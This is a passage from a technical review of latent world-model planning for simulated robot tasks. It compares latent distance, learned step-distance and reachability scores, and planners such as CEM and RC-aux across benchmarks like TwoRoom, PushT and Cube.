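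| Task | Agreement: LeWorldModel | Control | SCALE | Success: LeWorldModel | Control | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 91.1% | 92.3% | 99.9% |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 84.0% | 80.8% | 87.6% |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 68.9% | 73.8% | 76.8% |
| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 84.9% | 85.0% | 86.7% |
| PushT | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 86.0% | 89.9% | 89.1% |

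The TwoRoom results fit the explanation well, since SCALE raised both the agreement and the success rate while the control barely changed either. The PushT results do not fit, because the control did slightly better than SCALE with hardly any more agreement than LeWorldModel. DINO-WM had an agreement of 0.70 on PushT but succeeded only 70.0% of the time, and its prediction error was about eight times LeWorldModel's. A distance that matches the task state is of limited use if the model wrongly predicts where the block will end up.

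SCALE's target on TwoRoom is the straight-line distance between positions, which ignores the wall. This matters little for goals 25 steps away, which a single plan can reach.

### Rank agreement as the search narrows

These correlations all come from random plans or random pairs of frames, but CEM's candidates soon come to resemble one another. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang and colleagues checked how latent distance ranks candidates throughout a search. For 15 start-and-goal pairs on PushT, they executed CEM's candidates in the simulator and compared their ranking by latent distance to the goal with their ranking by real distance.

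The tests covered LeWorldModel and two variants with extra training tasks. The first variant learns to recover the action that led from one latent to the next. The second, DA-LeWM, also learns to predict the demonstrator's next action from the current latent and a goal latent. The planner uses neither extra output. All three models trained for only one pass through the data, which explains LeWorldModel's low success rate.

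| Model | Rank correlation, first pass | Halfway | Final elites | Success on PushT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.403 | 0.227 | 0.036 | 49.3% |
| Action recovery | 0.523 | 0.261 | −0.089 | 64.0% |
| DA-LeWM | 0.536 | 0.253 | −0.011 | 92.7% |

A linear formula predicted the task state about equally well from all three models' representations, with an R² of 0.89 or 0.90, so the amount of readable information does not explain their different success rates. Rank agreement explains only part of the difference, because the two variants ranked random plans about equally well but their success rates were 29 points apart. Each model comes from a single training run.

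By the end of the search, latent distance was almost no help in identifying the best of the 30 elites, whichever model computed it. This is partly unavoidable because the elites are so similar, but their remaining differences can still matter. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *D-JEPA* that, among the few candidates considered for execution, the one whose prediction is closest to the goal can do worse than another. They address this by training the model on the outcomes of executed candidates.

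The measure of real distance used to judge the latent distance has a similar fault, because the block's angle barely affects it even though the angle matters for the task. Wang and colleagues add up squared differences in seven simulator numbers without weighting them, so a block turned halfway round, an error of 3.14 radians, counts the same as a block 3.14 pixels out of place. The success criterion allows an error of 20 pixels but only 20°.

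### Noise, or position in another form?

Whether this explanation competes with the curved-sheet explanation depends on what the other 190 directions contain. In *Latent Projection for Latent Planning*, Jang and Ryoo (2026) describe much of their content as noise. They argue that the regulariser requires variance in every direction, so noise fills the directions that carry no signal.

Jang and Ryoo look for the useful directions without position labels. Suppose a direction's value at each step is $\lambda$ times its previous value plus a random change. If its variance is always 1, the random change must have variance $1 - \lambda^2$, which is about 2% of the total for $\lambda = 0.99$ and 75% for $\lambda = 0.5$. They fit a linear formula of this kind to all the directions together, ignoring the actions, and measure distance only in the most predictable ones. They use a separate set of problems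 to choose how many directions to keep.

With plans of ten predictor steps instead of five, this raised success on 50 TwoRoom problems from 60.0% to 96.7%, and on a U-shaped PointMaze from 42.0% to 96.7%. Keeping the same number of random directions gave no comparable gain. On PushT, Reacher and Cube there was little or no benefit. When Wang and colleagues removed the regulariser altogether, the latent distances of different plans became nearly identical, and success on PushT fell from 49.3% to 2.0%.

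On TwoRoom, however, the image depends only on the agent's position, as You and colleagues point out, so all 192 numbers are functions of position. This makes "noise" a misleading word for the remainder. A number that rises and falls quickly as the agent moves will look random when modeled with a linear formula that ignores the actions, even though position alone determines it.

Two measurements by Liangyu Li and colleagues support this reading. The position part made up only about 0.012% of the squared change in the latent between consecutive frames near the start of an episode, compared with 0.5–0.7% between predicted endpoints and goals. The remainder therefore changes a lot in a single step and then grows more slowly than the position part, as it would on a sheet that winds back and forth. When they removed the position part from the TRM's input, the TRM's rank correlation with the real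 outcomes hardly fell (from 0.615 to 0.587 in one model), so the remainder does hold information about how far away the goal is.

A coil has both properties. Suppose the latents lie on a coil of radius 2 that rises by 1 with every turn, and their height gives the agent's position. A state half a turn from the goal differs by 0.5 in height and lies on the opposite side of the coil, so its squared distance is 0.5² + 4² = 16.25. A state a full turn away lies directly above or below the goal, so its squared distance is only 1 and it looks much closer, although it is farther away. The projection corrects this by measuring only the height, and the graph from You and colleagues corrects it by measuring along the coil.

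The two explanations suggest different remedies on other problems. If a task concerns only the position of a cube, a distance along the sheet still includes every movement of the robot's arm, while a projection onto the right directions would leave the arm out. In the U-shaped corridor, by contrast, the latents contain only the agent's coordinates, so a projection has nothing to remove, and minimizing straight-line distance still keeps the agent at the start. The agent would get out by planning on a graph that follows the corridor.

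## Nearness to the goal and number of steps to it

A score that counted steps would also get the agent out of the U-shaped corridor. For any state $s$ with a route to the goal, other than the goal itself, the step distance satisfies

$$d(s,g) = 1 + \min_{a}\, d(s_a, g),$$

where $s_a$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. At least one action therefore lowers the step distance by exactly one. An agent that always takes such an action arrives by a shortest route, and it only has to look one step ahead. In the corridor, the first such action is the move down, although it raises the latent distance.

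Nearness and step count can also disagree where there are no walls. A ball rolling fast past its mark, one centimetre away, may take longer to settle there than a ball at rest ten centimetres away. A cup may be lying on its side exactly where the goal image shows it standing, and an agent that can only push cannot stand it up. In an open room where the agent moves equally fast in every direction, the two measures agree. Nearness is also useful when the goal is unreachable. If a robot has to put a cup on a shelf beyond its reach, every state it can get to is infinitely many steps from the goal, so the planner needs a spatial measure to pick the state that leaves the cup closest. For reachable goals, the planner needs to rank states by their number of steps to the goal, and spatial distance helps only as far as it gives the same ranking.

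### A score that improves as the agent moves away

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, which Singh published in August 2026 after the TwoRoom reproduction, examines why distant goals are so much harder to reach than near ones. It mainly studies a LeWorldModel that Singh retrained after correcting how the training code handled actions and images. This model reached 94% of goals at an offset of 25 with a budget of 50, but only 26% at an offset of 100 with a budget of 150.

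The predictions were good enough for much longer plans. At 25 steps ahead, as far as the planner looks, the predicted latent had 9% of the error that would come from assuming that nothing moves. At 75 steps ahead it had 19%. The latent distance, by contrast, hardly distinguishes one faraway place from another:

| True distance between two positions | Mean latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 units | 15.9 |
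| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

The latent distance levels off about 80 units from the goal, at a value close to the 19.6 expected for unrelated latents. Beyond about 120 units it falls by only a few per cent, but this means an agent far from its goal can improve its score by moving farther away. The weights that Maes and colleagues released have the same fault.

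In 26 of the 37 failed attempts at offset 100, the agent ended farther from the goal than it began, typically at 1.4 times the original distance. It reached every goal less than 60 units away, 37% of those between 60 and 100 units away, and 6% of those between 100 and 140.

### Replacing only the score

Singh then tried two other scores with the same encoder, predictor and search. Both resemble scores that Liangyu Li and colleagues used. One is the straight-line distance between positions that a linear formula decodes from the latents, with an average error of 1.7 units. The other is an estimate of the number of frames separating a pair, made by a small network trained on pairs of frames from the same recording.

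| Score | Correlation with spatial distance | Score across the wall relative to same room | Success, offset 25, budget 50 | Success, offset 100, budget 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | 0.43 | 0.96 | 94% | 26% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 0.99 | 1.00 | 92% | 88% |
| Learned from elapsed steps | 0.82 | 1.24 | 98% | 98% |

With the learned score, the agent did as well on distant goals as on near ones. Even with a budget of only 50 actions, it reached 92% of the distant goals, compared with 20% when it used the latent distance, so extra time does not explain the result.

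The wall column compares pairs of positions the same straight-line distance apart. The learned score was on average 24% higher for pairs separated by the wall than for pairs in the same room. The latent distance was 4% lower, so if anything it favours positions on the wrong side of the wall. Singh concludes that a planner needs a measure of reachability, because the learned score was worse than decoded position at measuring spatial distance, but planning with it succeeded more often.

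The experiment gives much stronger evidence that the latent distance was at fault than that counting steps works better than using position. The two replacement scores differ by only five problems in fifty. Even if the learned score solved every problem that decoded position solved, an exact paired test would give p = 0.06. *Progress-JEPA* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) provides a more direct comparison. Bai and Xiong computed the smallest number of actions between 2,048 pairs of TwoRoom states, half of them in different rooms, and checked how well several scores ranked the starting states for each goal. Straight-line distance between the true positions had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of actions, compared with 0.71 for their learned step score and 0.37 for LeWorldModel's latent distance. Their network differs from Singh's, but the result shows that in a room with one wall, position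 can order states by step count better than a network trained on steps.

Singh's first paper also gives reason to doubt that the wall causes most failures. Singh compared 110 problems with the goal in the same room to 110 with the goal across the wall, matched for straight-line distance. An early checkpoint reached 79% of the same-room goals and 40% of the others. Correcting the scale of the actions narrowed the gap, to 75% and 62%. The retrained model reached 15% and 21%, with no detectable difference between the two groups. The encoders also vary, and in one early checkpoint, latents from opposite sides of the wall were 1.79 times as far apart as latents from the same room, so that encoder's distances did reflect the wall.

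### Scoring imagined states

On the released weights, the ranking of the two replacement scores reversed. For goals 100 steps away, decoded position raised success from 14% to 70%, while the learned score raised it only to 34%. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* attributes the reversal to a mismatch between the latents of real frames that the learned score's network was trained on and the predicted latents it received during planning.

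The mismatch between real and imagined latents made little difference on the retrained model, where the network's average error rose from 12.5 frames on real latents to 12.9 on imagined ones. On the released model, whose one-step prediction error is about three and a half times as large, the network's error rose from 10.4 frames to 18.0. A linear formula is less sensitive to such drift because its output changes only in proportion to the change in its input.

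Singh retrained the network on imagined latents as well as real ones, which cut its error to 8.2 frames on imagined latents and 7.4 on real ones. The 34% success rate was measured after this retraining, so the mismatch in average error cannot be the whole explanation. The added latents came from predictions along recorded actions. CEM tries action sequences unlike any recording and keeps those with the lowest scores, so it may still find imagined latents that the network wrongly rates as close to the goal.

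### Better predictions, worse planning

Teams often choose a world model by its prediction error. Singh's four checkpoints show that this can work very badly when the planner uses latent distance. The prediction errors below are relative to a baseline that assumes nothing moves.

| Checkpoint | One-step error | Rank correlation of latent and true distance | Success, offset 25, budget 50 | Success, offset 100, budget 150 |
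|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early run A | 0.829 | 0.87 | 78% | 80% |
| Early run B | – | 0.85 | – | 66% |
| Retrained model | 0.116 | 0.45 | 94% | 26% |
| Released weights | 0.410 | 0.42 | 84% | 14% |

At offset 25, checkpoints that predicted more accurately succeeded more often. At offset 100, the worst predictor was by far the best planner. The order of the four checkpoints by planning success matched their order by rank correlation exactly, but matched their order by prediction error less closely. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* describes the most accurate predictor as the worst long-range planner, but in its own figures the released weights did worst. When the learned score replaced latent distance, the most accurate model did best, at 98%.

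These results come from one environment and one training run per checkpoint, and the checkpoints differ in more than accuracy. In both early runs, the predictor received only one of the five actions in each block, and the images were normalised differently. According to the second paper, the predictor in both early runs also received one past frame instead of three, but Singh's first paper lists three frames for run B. Any of these differences might have changed the latent distances, so the table does not show that accurate prediction damages them.

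Cheung and He (2026) ran a more controlled test in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*. They continued training LeWorldModel's released weights with the original objective, using three training seeds, and decoded each predicted latent to measure prediction error in physical units. On TwoRoom, the error fell by 93% and planning success changed by −0.7 percentage points (interval −4.2 to +3.1). On PushT, the error fell by 40% and success rose by 4.9 points.

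Nearly all the PushT gain came in the first of five passes through the data, when success rose from 90.0% to 94.4%. Across the fifteen checkpoints from the end of that pass onwards, the correlation between one-step error and success was −0.01. Success still had room to improve on problems where the block started in places that the recordings rarely cover, where it was 89% after the first pass and 88% after the fifth. However, the later checkpoints span only a 15% range of error, and one unchanged PushT model scored from 84% to 96% depending on the planner's random seed. The test can therefore rule out a strong, steady benefit from lower one-step error but would miss a small one.

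The size of a model's prediction error is a poor guide to how well planning will work, partly because planning depends on differences between candidate plans. Suppose the goal is at 0 on a line and two plans actually end at 1 and 2. If the model predicts both endpoints 10 units too far to the right, the mean squared error is 100, but the nearer plan still ranks first. If it predicts 1.6 for the nearer plan and 1.4 for the farther one, the mean squared error is 0.36, but the farther plan ranks first.

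Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, split prediction error into a part that all candidates from the same start share and a part that differs between them. They tested four other types of world model on four tasks, and the shared part was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations. In six of those, correcting only the differences ranked the candidates better than correcting only the shared part, even though it left more squared error. A shared error can also change the ranking. In the example above, shifting both endpoints by −5 puts them at −4 and −3, which reverses their ranking. In a separate test of LeWorldModel on PushT and Reacher, correcting the shared part helped more than correcting the differences.

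### Distances with a direction

Tipping a cup over takes one push, and undoing it may be impossible, so Euclidean distance, which is the same both ways, cannot match the step distance for both moves. Mathematicians call a distance that drops the requirement of symmetry a *quasimetric*. It is never negative, is zero only between a state and itself, and obeys the triangle inequality:

$$d(x,z) \le d(x,y) + d(y,z).$$

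Step distance is a quasimetric if infinity is allowed as a value. It satisfies the triangle inequality because a shortest route from $x$ to $y$ followed by a shortest route from $y$ to $z$ is a route from $x$ to $z$, and the shortest route from $x$ to $z$ cannot be longer than this one.

Hu (2026), in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, a paper from November 2026, builds direction into the latent space with a formula that counts only the coordinates that have to increase:

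$$d(x \to y) = \sum_i \max(0,\, y_i - x_i).$$

If an upright cup has the latent (3, 1) and a tipped cup has the latent (1, 1.5), the distance from upright to tipped is 0.5, and the distance back is 2. This distance is not strictly a quasimetric on the latents, because the distance from $x$ to a different point $y$ is zero whenever no coordinate of $y$ is larger than the same coordinate of $x$.

The encoder learns from the order of recorded frames. For each state $x$ it has to pick out a state $y$ that came later in the same recording from a batch of candidates $y_k$, by minimising

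$$-\log \frac{e^{-d(x \to y)}}{\sum_k e^{-d(x \to y_k)}}.$$

In the recordings, tipped cups follow upright ones but never the reverse, so training makes the distance from tipped to upright long without any label for irreversible events. The loss also replaces LeWorldModel's regulariser, because an encoder that gave every image the same latent could do no better than chance at picking the right candidate. The learned distance measures how often one state follows another, relative to how common the later state is. This is related to, but not the same as, the fewest steps between them.

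Hu tested the method, Sense, in small simulations with 32 by 32 pixel images and recordings of random actions. In Cup, a hard push can tip the cup, and in Cliff, the agent can walk off an edge. With goals up to 40 steps away, the baseline methods, including LeWorldModel, failed in 38–52% of Cup trials and 41–76% of Cliff trials, mostly by causing an irreversible event. Sense failed in 0% of Cup trials and 1% of Cliff trials. When Hu replaced the learned predictions with the true physics, LeWorldModel still failed in 54% of Cup trials and 42% of Cliff trials, so these failures are ranking shortcuts.

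The planner adds the directed distance to the goal and the directed distance back. The sum, $\sum_i |y_i - x_i|$, is symmetric, so direction affects planning only through the way it shapes the latents during training. To isolate that effect, Hu trained another encoder with the same loss but with the symmetric sum in place of the directed distance. On the farthest goals, 33% of this encoder's Cup trials and 7% of its Cliff trials ended in an irreversible event, compared with none for Sense. On Pendulum, a balancing task, about a fifth of trials ended in a fall with either encoder. All the distant goals came from sequences of safe steps, so the tests included no goal that requires a one-way move, such as tipping a cup onto its side.

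### Learned step distances before latent world models

Learning step counts predates LeWorldModel by several years. In *Search on the Replay Buffer*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019) trained an agent by reinforcement learning with a reward of −1 for every step until it reached its goal, so the best total reward from a state is minus its step distance to the goal. They used the learned values as edge lengths in a directed graph of states the agent had visited, and searched the graph for waypoints. A single wrong edge could ruin the result, because the search would exploit any "wormhole" between distant states that the network rated as close. Wrong edges across the wall spoiled the neighbourhood graph in TwoRoom in much the same way. Eysenbach and colleagues guarded against wormholes by combining several networks.

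In *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances*, Tian, Nair and colleagues (2020) used a learned step distance to score the images generated by a predictive model, much as Singh's planner does with latents. They explained that predicting the recorded number of steps overestimates the distance, because recorded routes are often roundabout. Their network learns a value $Q = \gamma^{d}$, where $d$ is the step distance and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, by making each state's value consistent with the next state's. This lets it combine parts of different recordings into a shorter route than any of them contains. Training must also include goals that the agent did not reach, because otherwise unreachable goals look too close. Tian and colleagues chose examples in which the robot's arm was in nearly the same place but the objects were probably not, so that the network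 could not rely on the arm alone.

In *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (2023), Wang, Torralba and colleagues restricted the learned function to quasimetrics because the optimal values for reaching goals always have that structure. They also designed a training objective for quasimetric functions.

### Other tasks and other planners

Step scores also help outside TwoRoom. Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, left a trained LeWorldModel unchanged and added a small network $f$ that maps its latents to a new space, where the score is $d(x,y) = \alpha \lVert f(x) - f(y) \rVert_2$ with a learned scale $\alpha$. Training takes three frames from one recording, an anchor $z_t$, a nearer one and a farther one, and penalises the network unless the farther frame scores higher by a margin $m$:

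$$\max\big(0,\; m + d(z_t, z_{\text{near}}) - d(z_t, z_{\text{far}})\big).$$

The network therefore learns only an order, and the resulting distance is symmetric. With a gradient-based planner, average success over three seeds rose from 18% to 59% in a maze with a four-legged robot, from 41% to 79% in a four-room version of TwoRoom, and from 40% to 51% on PushT with goals 75 steps away. On Cube it rose from 32% to 63%, but Yu and Ye also shortened the planning horizon there.

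For states 90 to 110 steps from the goal, the learned score still picked the nearer of two states five steps apart only 62–68% of the time, compared with 50–53% for the latent distance, which is about chance. Success also depended on which predicted states were scored, and fell to 4% on Cube when the learned score was averaged over the whole rollout. Yu and Ye suggest that averaging penalises the early moves a robot needs to get into position for a grasp.

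*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (August 2026) compares latent distance with a learned *critic*, a network that estimates the remaining steps. It learns from recordings by making each state's estimate agree with one step plus the estimate for the next state. The critic belongs to a family of networks that add a one-way term to an ordinary distance. Bai and Xiong use the same type, in the form

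$$d(x,y) = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(y) \rVert_2 + \max_k \max\big(0,\; \psi_k(x) - \psi_k(y)\big),$$

where $\phi$ and $\psi$ are learned functions of the latent. The results below all use CEM.

| Task | LeWorldModel, latent distance | LeWorldModel, critic | PLDM, latent distance | PLDM, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 25 steps | 84.0% | 100% | 93.3% | 100% |
| TwoRoom, 100 steps | 13.3% | 73.0% | 52.0% | 49.3% |
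| Reacher, within 0.05 radians | 80.3% | 63.3% | 80.0% | 56.3% |
| Cube, 25 steps | 74.0% | 80.0% | 62.7% | 75.3% |
| Cube, 100 steps | 58.0% | 77.7% | 58.7% | 69.3% |

The critic helped on Cube, where an agent that does nothing already succeeds 56% of the time at 25 steps and 45% at 100. It did not help PLDM with distant TwoRoom goals, and it made CEM clearly worse on Reacher. The search was part of the problem. The paper's planner, RP1, is a network that repeatedly revises one plan, using the critic's estimate for the plan's endpoint and the gradient of that estimate. With the same LeWorldModel and critic, RP1 reached 99.3% of the distant TwoRoom goals and 95.3% of the Reacher goals, though its developers used success in the simulator to choose which trained version to keep. It needs only 9 rollouts per decision instead of 9,000.

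Bai and Xiong's Progress-JEPA, from July 2026, trains a step score together with the encoder and predictor. Frames from the same recording should score the number of steps between them, and frames from different recordings should score at least a set minimum. On navigation and reaching the planner uses this score. On the two tasks with contact, Bai and Xiong kept the latent distance, for reasons that are clear when both scores use the same trained model and goals 25 steps away:

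| Task | Learned step score | Latent distance |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 100% | 99.0% |
| Reacher | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| PushT | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Cube | 77.0% | 82.2% |

The small advantage on Reacher depends on averaging the score over the rollout as well as taking it at the end. When only the endpoint was scored, Progress-JEPA's step score reached 74% in a single run, compared with 86% for an ordinary LeWorldModel with latent distance. This agrees with the poor result for CEM and the critic on the same task.

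The step score succeeded less often than latent distance on PushT, although it correlated better with the number of recorded steps (a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.79). Nearly all its failures came after the pusher had touched the block. It failed at that stage in about 14 of 50 attempts, compared with 6 for latent distance. Bai and Xiong attribute this to fine geometric detail that latent distance preserves and a step count does not. A block a few degrees out of line may be only a step or two from its target, but success depends on those last few degrees. Switching from the step score to latent distance near contact raised success to 78%, still below the 86% for latent distance throughout.

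Training on step counts might still improve the latents used to compute the ordinary distance. On Cube, Progress-JEPA with latent distance succeeded 82% of the time, and LeWorldModel 68%. The evidence on PushT is weaker. Bai and Xiong trained three models with the step-count loss and three without it, leaving out their other additions. Average success was 74.3% with the loss and 70.4% without it, and the interval for the difference ran from −3.6 to +11.0 points.

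## Whether the goal can be reached within the action budget

An agent can reach its goal only if the goal is no more steps away than the agent has actions left. Suppose an agent at the start of the U-shaped corridor is nine steps from its goal, has nine actions left, and plans three steps at a time. If it spends three actions waiting, it will still be nine steps away, with only six actions left. If it walks three steps along the route, it can reach the goal with its remaining six actions. The goal is eventually reachable after either plan, so checking only for eventual reachability would not distinguish them. In a maze with no one-way moves and no sealed-off areas, every state is eventually reachable from every other, so a planner cannot use this check to rank plans.

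A function that separates the two plans also has to depend on the number of steps allowed, $h$:

$$R^\star_h(s,g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d(s,g) \le h, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the step distance. In the example, $R^\star_6$ is 0 after waiting and 1 after walking. For any pair of states, the answer changes from no to yes once, when $h$ reaches the step distance. Knowing the answer at every budget is therefore the same as knowing the step distance, but the answer at a single budget only shows which side of that limit the goal is on.

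Naderian, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues (2020), in *C-Learning*, trained an agent on a version of this function years before the current latent planners. They used a probability instead of a yes or no, because actions can have uncertain results. Their $C^\star(s,a,g,h)$ is the probability of reaching $g$ from $s$ in at most $h$ steps if the agent takes action $a$ first and acts optimally afterwards. If the agent is not yet at the goal and has at least one step left,

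$$C^\star(s,a,g,h) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} C^\star(s',a',g,h-1)\Big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The probability never falls as the budget grows, and a larger budget may allow a slower but safer route.

A budget can also make a bad first move easier to recognise. Suppose one action leads to the goal in five steps and another in seven. A conventional value that shrinks by 1% per step gives them 0.951 and 0.932, so a small error in the network can reverse their order. With a budget of five steps, the correct values are 1 and 0.

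### Training a model on budgets

*Predictive but Not Plannable* applies the idea to LeWorldModel. Its method, RC-aux (Reachability-Correction auxiliary objective), keeps the encoder and predictor and adds two kinds of training.

The first kind concerns prediction. LeWorldModel's own loss checks one predictor step at a time, but a planner relies on a whole rollout. RC-aux runs the predictor for $K$ steps along recorded actions, feeding each output back in, and penalises the error at every step:

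$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \lVert \hat z_{t+k} - z_{t+k} \rVert_2^2,$$

with weights $w_k$. Small errors can grow along a rollout. If each step adds an error of at most $\epsilon$ and the predictor can stretch an existing error by a factor of up to 1.2, the error after five steps can reach $7.4\epsilon$. The multi-step loss acts on this accumulated error directly, though only for recorded actions, and CEM tries many others.

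Better predictions do not remove a ranking shortcut, so RC-aux also trains a small classifier, $R_\phi(z, z', h)$. It takes two latents and a budget, and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that the agent can get from the first to the second in time. The labels come from recordings. If frame $j$ comes $\Delta = j - i$ steps after frame $i$ in the same recording, the label is

$$y_{ijh} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h \ge \Delta, \\ 0 & \text{if } h < \Delta. \end{cases}$$

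Pairs of frames from different recordings also serve as unreachable examples. Some training pairs start from a predicted latent instead of an encoded image, because the classifier receives predicted latents during planning.

Suppose a recorded agent takes 10 steps to get from A to B. RC-aux labels this pair unreachable at a budget of 5 and reachable at a budget of 10. With only the second label, every pair from one recording would count as reachable and every pair from two recordings as unreachable. The classifier could then fit all its labels by detecting whether two frames come from the same recording, and ignore the budget. The label at budget 5 prevents this because A and B are identical in both examples, so only the budget $h$ can account for the different labels.

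### What the labels leave out

When two frames come from the same recording, a "reachable" label is always correct, because the recorded actions lead from one frame to the other within the budget, but an "unreachable" label may be false. For example, if the agent wandered on its way from A to B and four steps would have been enough, then labeling B "unreachable" at a budget of 5 is wrong.

The classifier averages over such cases. Suppose one in four recorded trips between two places takes 4 steps and the rest take 10. Based on those trips alone, the output that minimises the training loss at budget 5 is 0.25, although the goal can be reached within 5 steps. The pairs from different recordings can lower the output further, since two recordings may pass through the same spot.

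*Predictive but Not Plannable* shows that if the shortest recorded trip between two states is never more than $c$ times the step distance, then a recorded distance greater than $h$ guarantees a step distance greater than $h/c$. With $c = 2$, a goal judged "unreachable in 10 steps" from its recorded distance is only guaranteed to be more than 5 steps away.

Recordings are more roundabout in some tasks than in others. On TwoRoom, elapsed steps correlate fairly strongly with the length of the shortest route, but Liangyu Li and colleagues found that the rank correlation falls from 0.88 over all pairs to 0.78 for pairs whose route passes through the doorway. The labels are therefore less reliable for the pairs where the wall matters most.

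The Wall recordings that Zhou and colleagues made for DINO-WM are much less direct, with 1,920 episodes of 50 random steps each. After 50 independent steps in random directions, an agent is typically only about seven step lengths from where it started. A label taken from such a recording could mark a place as unreachable in 40 steps when about seven would be enough. On Cube, Zhao and colleagues found that the success of several methods did not fall steadily as the goal offset grew, and they caution that separation in a recording does not measure how hard a goal is to reach.

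### A discount for reachable goals

During planning, RC-aux applies the classifier to the intermediate latents of each candidate plan, with the number of steps left in the rollout as the budget. It keeps the highest output:

$$R(a) = \max_{1 \le k < H} R_\phi(\hat z_k, z_g, H-k).$$

The planner then reduces the terminal latent distance $C(a)$ if this number is high:

$$C_{\text{RC}}(a) = C(a) \cdot \max\big(m,\; 1 - \lambda R(a)\big).$$

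The planning weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and $m$ is a small positive floor. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the ordinary planner. A plan that never brings the goal within reach gets neither a penalty nor a discount.

Suppose the classifier returns 1 for plan A and 0 for plan B. Plan A wins if $(1-\lambda)\,C(A) < C(B)$, which means

$$\frac{C(A)}{C(B)} < \frac{1}{1-\lambda}.$$

With a weight of 0.35, A wins only if its undiscounted score is less than 1/0.65, or about 1.54, times B's. If B scores 10, A wins with 15, which the discount lowers to 9.75, but loses with 16, which becomes 10.4. Because these scores are squared distances, A must end less than about 1.24 times as far from the goal as B. The limit on the score ratio shrinks when the classifier is less certain. With outputs of 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 1 and 0, that limit is 1.19.

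The budget in this formula is the number of actions left in the current rollout, which may be far fewer than the number left in the attempt. In the corridor with a horizon of 3, a perfect classifier returns 0 for every plan because the goal is nine steps away, so all plans keep their ordinary scores and the agent stays where it is. Using the agent's nine remaining actions as the budget would identify walking as the better plan, but the weight would still have to be above 0.9 for walking, which scores 10, to beat waiting, which scores 1.

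With a horizon of 9, the discount can help a search that has not yet found the full route. A plan that takes one step down and then stays there scores 2 before the discount. It gets the discount because, after its first step, the goal is eight steps away and eight steps remain. At a weight of 0.85 its score drops to 0.3, so CEM prefers it to staying at the start, which scores 1, and can build on it in later passes. At a weight of 0.35 its score drops only to 1.3, so CEM prefers staying at the start.

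Taking the maximum over the rollout, however, gives the same discount to a plan that steps down and straight back up, wasting the opportunity. At a weight of 0.85, this plan scores 0.15, the same as a plan that walks eight steps and stops just short of the goal. The discount also cannot stop a prediction shortcut that appears to end exactly at the goal, because that plan's score is already zero.

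### Results on nearby goals

Wenyuan Li and colleagues tested RC-aux on 250 problems per task. On every task except Wall, the goals were 25 steps away and the action budget was 50. Wall had a budget of 60 and its own tuned planning horizon. On four of the tasks, the control was LeWorldModel with extra training on its original objective, so that RC-aux would not have the advantage of longer training. Wall had no released weights, so its control was a LeWorldModel trained from scratch.

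| Task | Planning weight | Control | RC-aux training, ordinary distance | RC-aux training and discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.85 | 50.4% | 72.4% | 83.6% |
| TwoRoom | 0.35 | 88.8% | 93.2% | 98.0% |
| Reacher | 0.35 | 82.8% | 81.2% | 87.2% |
| Cube | 0 | 72.8% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| PushT | 0.35 | 91.2% | – | 90.8% |

On Wall, two thirds of the improvement came from training and the rest from the discount. On TwoRoom, the two contributed about equally. On Reacher, the gain appeared only with the discount. On Cube, the discount has a weight of zero, so any gain comes from training.

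These figures do not show how much of the gain from training comes from multi-step prediction and how much from the reachability labels. If much of the improvement on Wall comes from better predictions, that improvement is weaker evidence about ranking shortcuts.

A comparison on identical problems shows which gains are solid. It uses the original LeWorldModel without the extra training, except on Wall.

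| Task | Solved only by RC-aux | Solved only by LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 85 | 2 |
| TwoRoom | 24 | 1 |
| Reacher | 32 | 17 |
| Cube | 15 | 6 |
| PushT | 14 | 13 |

Chance cannot plausibly explain the differences on Wall and TwoRoom. The evidence is much weaker for Reacher and Cube, where an exact paired test gives p = 0.04 and p = 0.08. These tests account for the choice of problems but not for variation between training runs, which can be large. Singh's retraining, for example, raised success on nearby TwoRoom goals from 84% to 94% without any reachability labels.

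RC-aux also helped when no planner was used. On LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten robot manipulation tasks, Wenyuan Li and colleagues trained a network to choose actions directly from the latents. Average success rose from 71.2% with LeWorldModel to 81.2% with RC-aux. Avoiding latent shortcuts cannot explain this gain, because nothing was minimising latent distance. The extra training evidently improves the representation in other ways too, and this may account for some of the improvement on the planning tasks.

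### The choice of weight

The planning weight differs widely between tasks. At 0.85, the value for Wall, a reachable plan can win with a score up to 6.7 times as high as its rival's, compared with 1.54 times on TwoRoom. Choosing a weight separately for each task makes the method look more dependable than it would be on a new task, where nobody knows the best value in advance. The weight on Cube is zero, so the results there provide no evidence for the discount.

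The TwoRoom value is also uncertain, because the paper lists 0.35 but the sample command on the project page for *Predictive but Not Plannable* sets it to 0.85. The results with the ordinary distance avoid this problem, and they show a clear benefit from training on Wall, a smaller one on TwoRoom and none on Reacher.

### A stronger result without reachability training

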